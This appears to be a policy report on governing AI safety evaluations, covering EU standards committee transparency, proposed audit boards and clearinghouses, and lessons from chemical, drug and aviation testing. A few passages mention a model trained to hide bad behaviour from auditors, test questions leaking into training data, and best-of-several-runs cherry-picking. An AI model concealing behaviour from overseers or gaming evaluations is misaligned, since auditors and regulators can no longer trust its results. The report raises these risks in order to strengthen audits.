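In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority on JTC 21, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. By February 2026 it was citing a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

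The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample counted as independents, the share of people who do not come from companies would rise from 45 to 62 per cent. Outsiders cannot check whether the survey counted consultants this way, because its results are on the standards bodies' internal platform.

The Commission also pointed out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The EU gives that organisation and three others, which represent consumers, workers and environmental groups, a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all kinds of standards. The four organisations can argue for changes to a draft but cannot vote on it.

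### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It cited the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

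Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho wrote that this seemed hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

The European Commission replied that the quotation left out its mention of its power to reject a finished standard. It now accepted responsibility for "detailed monitoring" of the process and for checking final drafts against the law. But it refused to apply the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

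That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it is no argument against disclosure, because a committee can publish a member's employer without excluding the member. The Commission said it did not hold the experts' affiliations and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC's rules also forbid participants to reveal who else attended a meeting. The two bodies replied that anyone can comment during the public enquiry and that they had done more than usual to inform the public, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

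In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

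The decision weakens the claim that the Commission has left the rules to industry without supervision. It does not settle whether companies have too much influence within the committee, because the Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, not private standards bodies.

### Public access to the standards

Campaigners for open standards had more success in court. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for standards on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice overturned that refusal, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Fortuna reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding*. The Commission therefore has to provide harmonised standards on request, although a full set for one law can cost hundreds of euros to buy.

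CEN and CENELEC replied that the standards were still under copyright, so a person who obtains one may not be free to reproduce it. The ruling also threatens their income from selling standards, which funds some of their work.

The European Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. It holds that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no similar right to see drafts, agendas or minutes. By that reasoning, people should have been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but not the record of how the committee wrote it. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

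Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Fortuna that despite the ruling, a narrow group of experts was still writing standards on fundamental rights behind closed doors. Publishing the minutes would reduce the secrecy, but it would not show that a committee should be making such decisions. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, had already argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

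However, JTC 21 writes standards for high-risk uses such as hiring. For tests of dangerous capabilities, critics worry more about developers who test their own models or choose who tests them.

### An audit standards board

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues propose a permanent board to write and update auditors' methods. They think fixed audit standards are inadequate and can do harm.

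One reason for an independent authority is that AI systems change quickly. Within a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images, so an audit standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do. Outsiders can also extend a model. In early 2023, the program AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which no earlier audit of the model had tested for. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as other technology improves, such as software for designing biological molecules.

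An outdated standard does harm if people keep trusting it. Manheim and colleagues describe several ways this can happen:

- Companies treat a limit as a target. If a refusal test has a pass mark of 95 per cent and refusals annoy customers, a developer whose model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests has a reason to let the rate fall towards 95.
- Questions from a published test get into the training data, so the model's score rises without the model becoming safer.
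- A developer that repeatedly trains and tests a model against a simple audit may teach it to hide bad behaviour from the auditor.
- Different organisations publish inconsistent standards, and nobody has the authority to retire the old ones.

Their alternative works roughly like this:

1. The board decides what audits should cover, after continuing discussions with developers, auditors, regulators, the public and people whom AI systems may harm.
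2. Auditors examine the company as well as the model, including its training data, its management and whether staff feel able to report problems. They may also test unfinished versions during training.
3. They work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, but the terms of those agreements are public, so readers know what the auditors cannot reveal.
4. They report every serious failure they find, even if the company fixes it before release.
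5. Regulators and lawmakers decide which findings are unacceptable.
6. The board adds new tests when new capabilities or concerns appear.

The fourth step differs from how a developer normally uses testing. If an auditor found that a model gave out nerve agent recipes, the developer could train it to refuse those particular requests and pass a second test. Manheim and colleagues would still want the first result recorded, because it shows that the developer's own checks missed the problem and that similar faults may remain.

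Their criticism is convincing for tests with fixed questions, but less so for standards in general. Rules on sampling, record-keeping and auditors' independence don't become outdated whenever a model gains a new skill. A board could also add to the confusion by publishing its own standards alongside those of ISO, NIST and the institutes. To prevent that, a law would have to give the board's methods priority.

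### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on the auditors, arguing that claims about AI safety "rely entirely" on evaluations by the developers or by vendors they choose. This overstates the problem, because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models are also expected to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But developers usually still have a large say in who tests their models and on what terms.

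The proposed clearinghouse would be a federal body with four tasks:

1. It oversees AI auditing firms on the government's behalf.
2. It accredits firms that meet minimum benchmarks and standards.
3. It collects fees from developers that opt in, and uses the money to support auditors, including new firms.
4. It assigns an accredited auditor to each audit.

The most distinctive part of the plan is that the clearinghouse assigns auditors to developers. A developer that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one next year, and the auditor knows this. If the clearinghouse chooses the auditor, the auditor does not lose future work by reporting bad results. Researchers have tested similar changes to auditors' pay in other industries.

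The opt-in fee is a weakness because developers that expect good results have the most reason to join, while those with poor safety practices can stay out unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires an audit. Accreditation also requires a written description of what a competent audit involves, so the clearinghouse would still need something like Manheim and colleagues' board, or a standards committee, to supply the methods.

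### Licensed private verifiers

A third design relies on competition. Lawmakers set the goals, a public authority licenses private verifiers, and the verifiers compete to develop better ways of checking whether developers meet the goals. The advocacy group Fathom argues in its *Congressional Briefing* that such a market would reward rigour and continuous improvement. It would also spare the government from choosing a single method while the science is still developing.

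Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress are all converging on independent verification. Fathom promotes the policy, so it may be overstating how much they agree.

According to Airia's *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*, a software vendor's summary of the draft, large developers would be audited every six months. States would license the auditors, who could have no direct business relationship with the developer. The auditors would check whether developers meet their duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and would be protected from civil liability for their conclusions. The draft does not specify what evidence would prove compliance.

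Without agreement on what evidence an audit requires, competition could make audits worse. If developers can choose among verifiers, one that asks for less evidence will be cheaper and easier to pass. The licensing authority would have to compare verifiers' work, perhaps by having two of them audit the same model separately, and withdraw licences from those that kept missing serious faults. The liability shield makes this supervision more important, because it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

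### What an Illinois auditor would check

An Illinois law from July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on the standard the auditors apply.

An auditor could check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. That would expose broken promises, but a vague framework would be easier to satisfy than a precise one. An auditor could instead use a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which would show how the company manages AI but not what its models can do. A test of dangerous capabilities would be more informative, but no published standard or government guidance sets a pass mark for one. Unless that changes by 2028, two careful auditors could reach conclusions that nobody can compare.

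### Cost, expertise and political control

Independent audits need skilled people, access to models and a lot of computing power. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reported that respondents to the agency's consultation thought there were too few qualified evaluators. They also named poor access to data and computing power, a lack of funding and incomplete standards as obstacles. NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming.

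A new authority would not by itself create more experts, so it would have to compete for them with government institutes and with developers, which can usually pay more. Reliable funding could attract new firms over time, which gives the clearinghouse an advantage over a board that only writes methods. But the federal draft would require audits every six months, which would probably strain existing auditors and might encourage them to rely on quick checklists.

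Because there are few large developers, each verifier could also depend on a handful of clients. If ten developers divided their work equally among five verifiers, each verifier would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. Some of NTIA's respondents worried that auditors would be captured by the companies that hire them. A shared fund would reduce this dependence. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests one with clear rules on who qualifies as an assessor and an approved list of methods that can be updated as the technology changes. It adds that money is not enough without professional rules and checks on each assessor's work.

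Political control is the hardest problem for an American authority. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight, so it prefers private auditors to a federal agency that tests models itself. But the clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and a government that wanted to protect or punish a developer could pressure whoever accredits and assigns the auditors.

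Industry fees would protect the clearinghouse from budget cuts, but developers could then threaten to leave the scheme. Compulsory fees, fixed terms for board members and random assignment of auditors would make both kinds of pressure harder to apply. State licensing would spread power further, though developers might look for the state with the most lenient rules. Publishing the audit methods and the reasons for each decision would be useful under any of the three designs and is close to what the campaigners asked of JTC 21.

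### Five questions that divide the three views

The case for an independent authority is strongest on who should do the testing, because a developer that controls its own auditor has a conflict of interest. The case is weaker on the tests themselves, because an authority faces the same gaps in the science as a committee or an institute. Supporters of the three views disagree on five questions that evidence from other industries can help answer.

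| Question | Formal standards now | Specialist institutes first | Independent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a test reliable enough to standardise? | Early, starting with the parts that are ready | Once specialists agree on it | When the authority adopts it, with regular reviews |
| Should rules name the tests or only the goals? | Standards should turn legal goals into measurable requirements | A standard sets the duty and an institute supplies the test | Lawmakers set the goals, and a board or verifier chooses the tests |
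| Can the tests keep up with the technology? | Committees can revise them faster than legislators can | Institutes can revise them faster than committees can | A permanent board or competing verifiers can keep improving them |
| Who should run the tests? | Developers or accredited laboratories | Institutes or evaluators with public approval | Auditors who are independent of the developer |
| Does passing a test predict safety in use? | Partly, if the standard states its limits | Only if the result holds outside the test | Not by itself, so auditors should also examine the company |

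## When is a test reliable enough to standardise? Evidence from medicines and chemicals

Chemical regulators largely agree that before a test is standardised, several laboratories must have run it on the same samples and reached similar results, and there must be evidence that the results are related to real harm. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) calls the first property reliability and the second relevance. A test can be reliable without being relevant if its results are consistent but unrelated to harm.

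### How a chemical test becomes an OECD guideline

The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to find out whether a chemical irritates skin, harms fish or has some other effect. A new test usually reaches a guideline in these steps:

1. A laboratory develops the test and writes a detailed protocol, including the rule for turning measurements into a verdict.
2. It shows that it can repeat its own results, and at least one other laboratory tries the protocol.
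3. Several laboratories test the same chemicals under code names, so that nobody knows what the answer should be. This is called a ring trial.
4. Independent scientists review the data.
5. The OECD's member countries adopt the test by consensus.

Adoption has a large practical benefit because of an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a company tests a pesticide in Japan by an OECD guideline and follows the OECD's rules on laboratory practice, German regulators must accept the data and cannot ask for the test to be repeated. Each government still decides what data it requires and what to conclude from them. The OECD has harmonised more than 160 test methods since 1981, according to one of its leaflets.

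The time it takes to validate and adopt a test varies a lot. The ring trial for KeratinoSens, a skin allergy test, took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD didn't adopt the test until 2015. Laboratory work on a fish gill cell test took less than two years, and adoption took another five. The quickest example in *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology*, a commentary that defends ring trials, took three years from start to finish. ICAPO (2026), a group of animal protection organisations that takes part in the OECD's work, says projects typically stay on the work plan for one to three years, though much of the laboratory work can come before that.

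According to the commentary, the delay often comes at the start, because developers send a test to other laboratories before they have finished working on it. The ring trial itself is often not the slowest part. A ring trial of an AI test could be even quicker, because no living tissue has to be shipped between laboratories. Writing a protocol that other laboratories can follow would probably take longer than running it.

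The OECD has not always required all this. According to its guidance, most of its guidelines grew out of tests that had been in routine use for years, and regulators accepted them without formal validation. New tests are now judged against some of those older ones, which is a problem if the older tests give variable results. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* therefore reviews how far repeated animal studies agree, in order to set a fair benchmark for their replacements. AI committees could similarly accept popular benchmarks on the basis of routine use, but few of these stay useful long enough to build up a comparable history.

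The OECD is revising its 2005 guidance on validating test methods, partly because the process takes so long. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the revised guidance will include clearer criteria for when a method is ready. Some have proposed skipping ring trials to save time.

### What goes wrong in ring trials

The commentary's case against skipping them rests on a list of tests that worked in one laboratory and failed in others:

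- In a test on embryonic stem cells, the cells had to float but kept sticking to the dishes. The laboratories had ordered the same product from the same supplier, which had probably sterilised the dishes differently for the American market.
- In a test of whether chemicals kill cells, the laboratory with the most experience got different results from the other two. Its staff had been adding a growth-enhancing treatment to their plates, which made the cells less sensitive.
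- In an early trial of a test for DNA damage, two laboratories found no effect from a substance included because it was known to cause one.
- In a test for hormone effects, agreement between laboratories was only 54 per cent (14 out of 26) for substances that block oestrogen. Work on the test stopped after 2012.

These examples show that a competent laboratory can follow a protocol in good faith and still get a different answer because of details nobody thought to write down. They do not show how often tests fail, because supporters of ring trials picked them. In AI evaluation, the equivalents of the sterilised dish include a default setting that changes between software releases and a helpful line that experienced staff add to every prompt out of habit.

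### How far apart two laboratories can be

Chemists have a standard way of measuring this disagreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory tests the same item again within a short time, with the same operator and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories do the testing. Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies*, sets out how the two are related:

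*reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance*

The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and the variance is its square. In 95 per cent of cases, two single results from different laboratories should differ by less than about 2.8 reproducibility standard deviations. The 2.8 is 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95 per cent, times the square root of two, because both results contain error and their variances add.

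Suppose a ring trial of the refusal test found a standard deviation of 1 percentage point within laboratories and 3 points between them. The variances, 1 and 9, add up to 10, so the reproducibility standard deviation is the square root of 10, or about 3.16 points. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives about 8.9 points.

Two laboratories testing the same model could easily get scores six percentage points apart. That would be a serious problem for a pass mark of 95 per cent. If one laboratory reported 97 per cent for one model and another reported 91 per cent for a second, the first model would pass and the second would fail, even though the gap might come from the laboratories rather than the models.

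Adding more questions would barely reduce the limit, because most of the error comes from differences between laboratories. Even if each laboratory repeated the test until its own random error disappeared, the limit would fall only from 8.9 to 8.4 points. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's true score is at least 95, a developer would need a score of about 100.2 from a single laboratory, which is impossible. An average across four laboratories would need to reach only 97.6.

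The limit for comparisons within one laboratory is much lower, at 2.8 points, so a laboratory that tested both models itself could distinguish a score of 97 from one of 91, provided its way of running the test affected both models in the same way. A regulator that only needs to rank models could use one laboratory, but a pass mark that any accredited laboratory may apply needs good reproducibility.

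These figures are approximate. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) covers only measurements on a continuous scale and assumes that every laboratory tests an identical item. A refusal rate near 100 per cent can fall further than it can rise. Giving every laboratory an identical item is easier in AI than in toxicology when the developer can share the same model file, but harder when laboratories use the model through an online service that the developer keeps updating.

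A ring trial must also include enough laboratories to measure the spread between them. Horwitz's protocol calls for at least eight laboratories and five materials, with an absolute minimum of five laboratories. Under the OECD's guidance, three or four laboratories may often be adequate because animal tests are expensive. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true spread of laboratory averages could be about six times the estimate from three laboratories, but only about twice the estimate from eight. Organisers may remove outliers, but no more than two laboratories in nine, so they cannot create agreement by excluding every laboratory that disagrees.

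### ICH E14, a drug test that changed

Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats. The delay appears on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval, and in rare cases it can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. Companies had withdrawn several drugs for this reason, including the antihistamine terfenadine, before ICH adopted guideline E14 in 2005. ICH is an international body in which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical guidelines.

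E14 called for a dedicated heart-rhythm study of most new drugs that enter the bloodstream. Healthy volunteers usually take the drug at normal and high doses, a placebo, and a second drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. The result is negative if the upper bound of the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the drug's average effect is below 10 milliseconds. If the result is positive, the company can keep developing the drug but has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials.

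The second drug has a known effect, so researchers can use it to check whether the study is able to detect one. If the study misses that effect, they cannot trust a finding that the new drug has none. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because they cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks a skill or was prompted poorly. They could include a model deliberately trained to have a dangerous capability. If their methods fail to bring out the capability in that model, a low score for any other model is little evidence that it lacks the capability.

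Because the rule uses the confidence interval, the company is responsible for measuring the effect precisely enough. A drug with an average effect of 4 milliseconds passes if the standard error is 2 milliseconds, which puts the upper end of the interval at 7.3. If a smaller or less careful study has a standard error of 4, the upper end rises to 10.6 and the drug fails. Under a similar rule, the first section's model would fail a 95 per cent pass mark, because the lower end of its interval is about 93.7 per cent. At the same refusal rate, the developer would need to test more than 1,000 requests to raise the lower end above 95 per cent.

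ICH has revised the method several times through published questions and answers. The biggest change came in December 2015, when ICH let companies replace the dedicated study with an analysis of how the interval changes as the amount of drug in the blood rises. Companies can often collect those data in early trials they have to run anyway.

Before that change, researchers tried the new approach on six drugs whose effects they already knew, with nine people on each drug and six on placebo. It detected the effect of all five drugs that lengthen the interval and correctly identified the sixth as having no such effect. In 2022 ICH added guidance on combining human results with laboratory and animal data.

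The 10-millisecond criterion stayed the same through these changes, while meeting it became cheaper. Even so, companies waited a decade for an alternative to the dedicated study. Experts from eight regulated fields, consulted for Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, agreed that early design choices are difficult to scale down or undo. An AI committee could make revision easier by keeping a set of reference models with known behaviour and checking each new version of a test against them.

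### Biomarkers and the context of use

The US drug regulator, the FDA, has a separate scheme for approving biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease or damage, such as a protein in urine. Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker for a stated purpose, which it calls the context of use, any company can rely on the biomarker for that purpose without justifying it again.

Regulators can accept a test for only a very narrow use. In 2008 the FDA accepted seven urinary proteins as signs of kidney damage in rat studies. Ten years later it qualified a set of six, some of them the same, for early trials in healthy people. The evidence from rats had not been enough to support decisions about humans.

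The FDA qualified only eight biomarkers or sets of biomarkers under the scheme between 2008 and 2018, and none in the following six years, even though Congress had written the scheme into law in 2016. The count understates how much companies use biomarkers, because a company can also ask the FDA to accept one for a single drug. But it suggests that few developers will pay for the evidence behind a general approval when competitors can use the result for free. The OECD's *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* records a similar complaint about chemical tests, along with calls for more public money.

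For AI, specifying a context of use would limit the claims people could base on a test. A committee might approve the refusal test for single requests in English to a chatbot without tools. The committee would need new evidence before anyone used the score to judge an agent that can browse the web and run code.

### Fraud and Good Laboratory Practice

Validation shows that a method can work, but not that a particular laboratory carried it out. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test, near Chicago, was one of the largest commercial toxicology laboratories in the United States. FDA inspectors found serious problems there in 1976, and investigators later found that data had been invented and that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it. Regulators had relied on the company's studies for many drugs and pesticides. A jury convicted three former executives in 1983.

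The scandal, along with poor work at other laboratories, led the FDA to issue rules on Good Laboratory Practice in 1978. The OECD adopted its own version in 1981. A laboratory must write the study plan in advance, name one person responsible for the study, keep the raw data, and have staff outside the study check the work. Government inspectors can then compare the report with the records.

Following Good Laboratory Practice does not make a bad test good, so the OECD also requires a validated guideline before other countries have to accept the data. An AI evaluator could cheat more easily than Industrial Bio-Test did, by running a test five times and reporting the best score. The AI institutes already ask for full logs in their guidance. Logs would deter cheating more if an inspector could demand to see them and the evaluator had registered the test plan before the first run.

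### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Government AI institutes have tested models together since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise on one of Meta's Llama models. A second exercise in 2025 tested two models in ten languages, and a third tested agents, including their hacking skills and whether they leaked sensitive information. The institutes treated the exercises mainly as a way to improve their methods, such as how to translate prompts and when to trust a model to score another model's answers.

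The exercises were useful but were not ring trials in the chemists' sense. In much of the multilingual work, each institute tested the models in its own language. A gap between the Japanese and French scores could therefore come from the models, the translation or the institutes' procedures, and nobody can separate these causes afterwards. The institutes do not appear to have published a between-laboratory standard deviation for any safety test.

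AISI expects the network's shared guidance to make evaluations more comparable. The network has ten members, so it could check this in a trial with eight laboratories. If each laboratory ran the refusal test twice on five models, the trial would produce 80 results from 16,000 replies, a modest amount of work for software.

Blinding would be harder. A coordinator could give the models code names, but evaluators could identify many of them by asking who made them, and experienced evaluators may recognise their style.

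### NIST's statistical models

NIST has worked on the statistics of a single evaluator's results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the chance of a correct answer from the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and separate the different sources of variation. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, NIST applied the approach to 22 AI models on three well-known benchmarks.

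The document distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. If the first section's model always refuses the same 192 requests, its score on that fixed set has no error, and the margin of nearly three points applies only to its score on the wider set of similar requests. Evaluators who do not specify which accuracy they are reporting can make a result look far more precise than it is.

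Estimates of difficulty could also help a committee choose questions. A request that every model refuses does not distinguish between them. If a weak model gets a question right and all the strong ones fail, the answer key may be wrong. The same kind of statistical model can include a term for the laboratory, but only if several laboratories supply results.

### How consistent AI agents are

Repeatability within one laboratory is already a problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability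 of 20 per cent.

The team measured an agent's consistency on a task as *(2p − 1)²*, where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A benchmark that reports average success would rate two agents as equal if both succeed 70 per cent of the time, but their consistency scores can differ. An agent that always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 70 per cent chance on every task scores 0.16 over many runs.

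Consistency was low across all 15 models, even though the team turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Agents handled tool failures well but often did worse when someone reworded the task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

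A test can still be useful when an agent is inconsistent, because errors average out over many tasks. But the team had few τ-bench tasks to average over. If an agent had a 70 per cent chance of passing each of 26 tasks, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Two runs in the same laboratory could then differ by up to 25 points. Averaging five runs of every task would reduce that limit to about 11 points.

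The team used only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A ring trial might miss such errors, since every laboratory would apply the same wrong key and agree. Removing the faulty tasks noticeably changed how well calibrated the agents appeared, because the old key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

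Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up for each benchmark and a language model to judge safety violations. Because the results all come from one team, they show repeatability and sensitivity to test conditions, and results could vary more between laboratories. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty.

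### Which AI tests would pass today

No AI safety test appears to have completed a validation like the OECD's, so the table gives judgements about how each kind of test would probably perform in one.

| Kind of test | Likely result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with fixed settings | Could pass on reliability | Little evidence that the score predicts harm |
| Refusal test with fixed requests and a written scoring rule | Ready for a ring trial after a pilot | Scoring evasive replies in the same way everywhere |
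| Agent tasks, such as hacking exercises | Needs more development | Inconsistent agents, faulty tasks and different software set-ups |
| Expert red teaming | Would fail as a test method | No fixed procedure to repeat |

A committee choosing tests has to weigh reliability against relevance, because the tests that are easiest to repeat are the least informative about dangerous capabilities. Multiple-choice questions are the most reliable, while red teaming is the most relevant but gives results that depend on whom the committee hires.

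Two of the OECD's conditions would need adapting for AI tests. Under its 2005 guidance, the full protocol should be in the public domain. That is fine for a skin test, but publishing an AI test's questions would let developers train on them. An independent custodian could hold the questions and let reviewers inspect them. At the time, the OECD also had a policy against tests that depend on equipment or material from a single source. A refusal test that uses one company's model to score the replies has that weakness, and the company may retire the model before the standard comes up for review.

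The evidence from chemicals supports having specialists agree on a test before a committee standardises it. It gives less support to waiting for years, because a ring trial can be short and often reveals what a protocol has left out. An institute could run a ring trial on the refusal test now and give the committee a measurement of the test's error along with the draft.

Red teaming needs a trial that measures the testers rather than the method. Horwitz's protocol separates studies of a method from studies of laboratories. In a laboratory study, each laboratory may choose its own method, and the organisers compare its result with a known value. For red teaming, a coordinator could plant ten flaws in a model, give copies to several red teams and count how many each team finds. An accreditation body could use that count to check the testers' skill, even though the attacks change every time.

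## Should rules name the tests or only the goals? Evidence from aviation standards

Once a test is reliable enough to standardise, lawmakers must decide how the law should use it. A prescriptive rule names the test a product must pass or the design it must have. A goal-based rule, which aviation regulators call performance-based, states the required result and lets a standard or the applicant supply the method. A prescriptive rule might require models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of requests. A goal-based rule might require that a model not give people meaningful help in making a nerve agent, and a developer could offer the refusal test as part of its evidence of compliance.

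Prescriptive rules are easier to check, and companies know in advance what they have to do, but such rules go out of date sooner. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit observes in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that the more detailed a certification is, the shorter its useful life tends to be. A goal lasts longer, but somebody has to judge whether each proposed method meets it.

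### The rewrite of Part 23

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. It used to sort them by weight and engine type and prescribe much of their design. This worked while light aircraft were simple. When manufacturers began to build high-performance light aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened the rules, which then applied to simple aircraft too. A manufacturer with a new technology often needed a special condition or an exemption. Most people in the industry thought that avoiding novel designs was the only way to reduce the business risk.

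Congress ordered a change in 2013, and the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced the prescriptive requirements with goals from 30 August 2017. For example, the FAA condensed 32 rules on the design and placement of instruments into one, according to *Aviation Certification* (2020) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The new rule broadly requires instrument markings to be conspicuous and to show their function clearly.

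Much of the detail moved to ASTM International, a private standards body. Its committee on small aircraft includes manufacturers, FAA staff and foreign regulators. The system works like this:

1. The ASTM committee writes or updates a standard and votes on it.
2. The FAA reviews the standard and announces which parts it accepts as a means of compliance, sometimes with changes.
3. A manufacturer chooses an accepted standard, falls back on the old prescriptive rules, or proposes its own method for the FAA to judge.
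4. FAA staff check the design against the chosen method.

The FAA accepts particular editions, so each revision has to wait for a review. It accepted the 2021 edition of the main standard in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022), and in May 2024 it announced that it had reviewed the 2023 edition as a basis for complying with 65 sections of Part 23.

### The effect on cost, speed and safety

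In 2016 the FAA forecast that its rule change would bring $27.8 million in benefits and $3.9 million in costs. Safety made up $17.9 million of the benefits, apparently because the FAA added new requirements on stalls and icing at the same time. The forecast benefit of switching to goals was therefore mainly the other $9.9 million, in saved costs.

The new system started slowly. The FAA accepted its first ASTM standards in May 2018, nine months after the rule took effect. According to GAO, it then made no decisions on any others until September 2020, while ASTM released four updates. This was partly because the FAA had reassigned the person who coordinated the reviews. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its own method. FAA staff said another had to produce ten times as much documentation as before, because no document showed which parts of the ASTM standards met which regulation.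 By July 2020 the FAA had approved 11 modifications to existing aircraft under the new rules, but no new aircraft design.

The FAA published the missing guide to the standards in March 2022 and instructions for its staff that June. GAO has since closed all seven of its recommendations, including one to measure whether the new rules work. The FAA's figures from March 2025 leave many questions unanswered.

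| Aim | What the FAA reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost and faster approval | Approval times had fallen | Whether approval is quicker than under the old rules |
| More innovation | No special conditions or exemptions under the new rules | Whether manufacturers now try more new designs |
| Better safety | Too few aircraft in service to analyse trends | Whether accident rates have changed |

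The result on innovation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a rule that prescribes no design leaves little to be exempted from. Better evidence comes from a company developing an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. It told GAO that it would have sought its first certification abroad if the United States had kept the old rules.

Goal-based rules can also cause problems for firms that modify aircraft. A manufacturer's own method of compliance is proprietary, so a firm that later changes the aircraft may not know what the original approval depended on. Companies that adapt another developer's AI model could have the same problem if the developer keeps its safety evidence secret.

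### Why software rules cover development work

Aviation is more prescriptive about software. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, publishes as ED-12C. Developers must write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, test the code against the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. The amount of this work required depends on the software's level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety.

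The standard covers development because testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give the target for a safety-critical function such as flight control as no more than one failure in a billion hours. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

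*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small*

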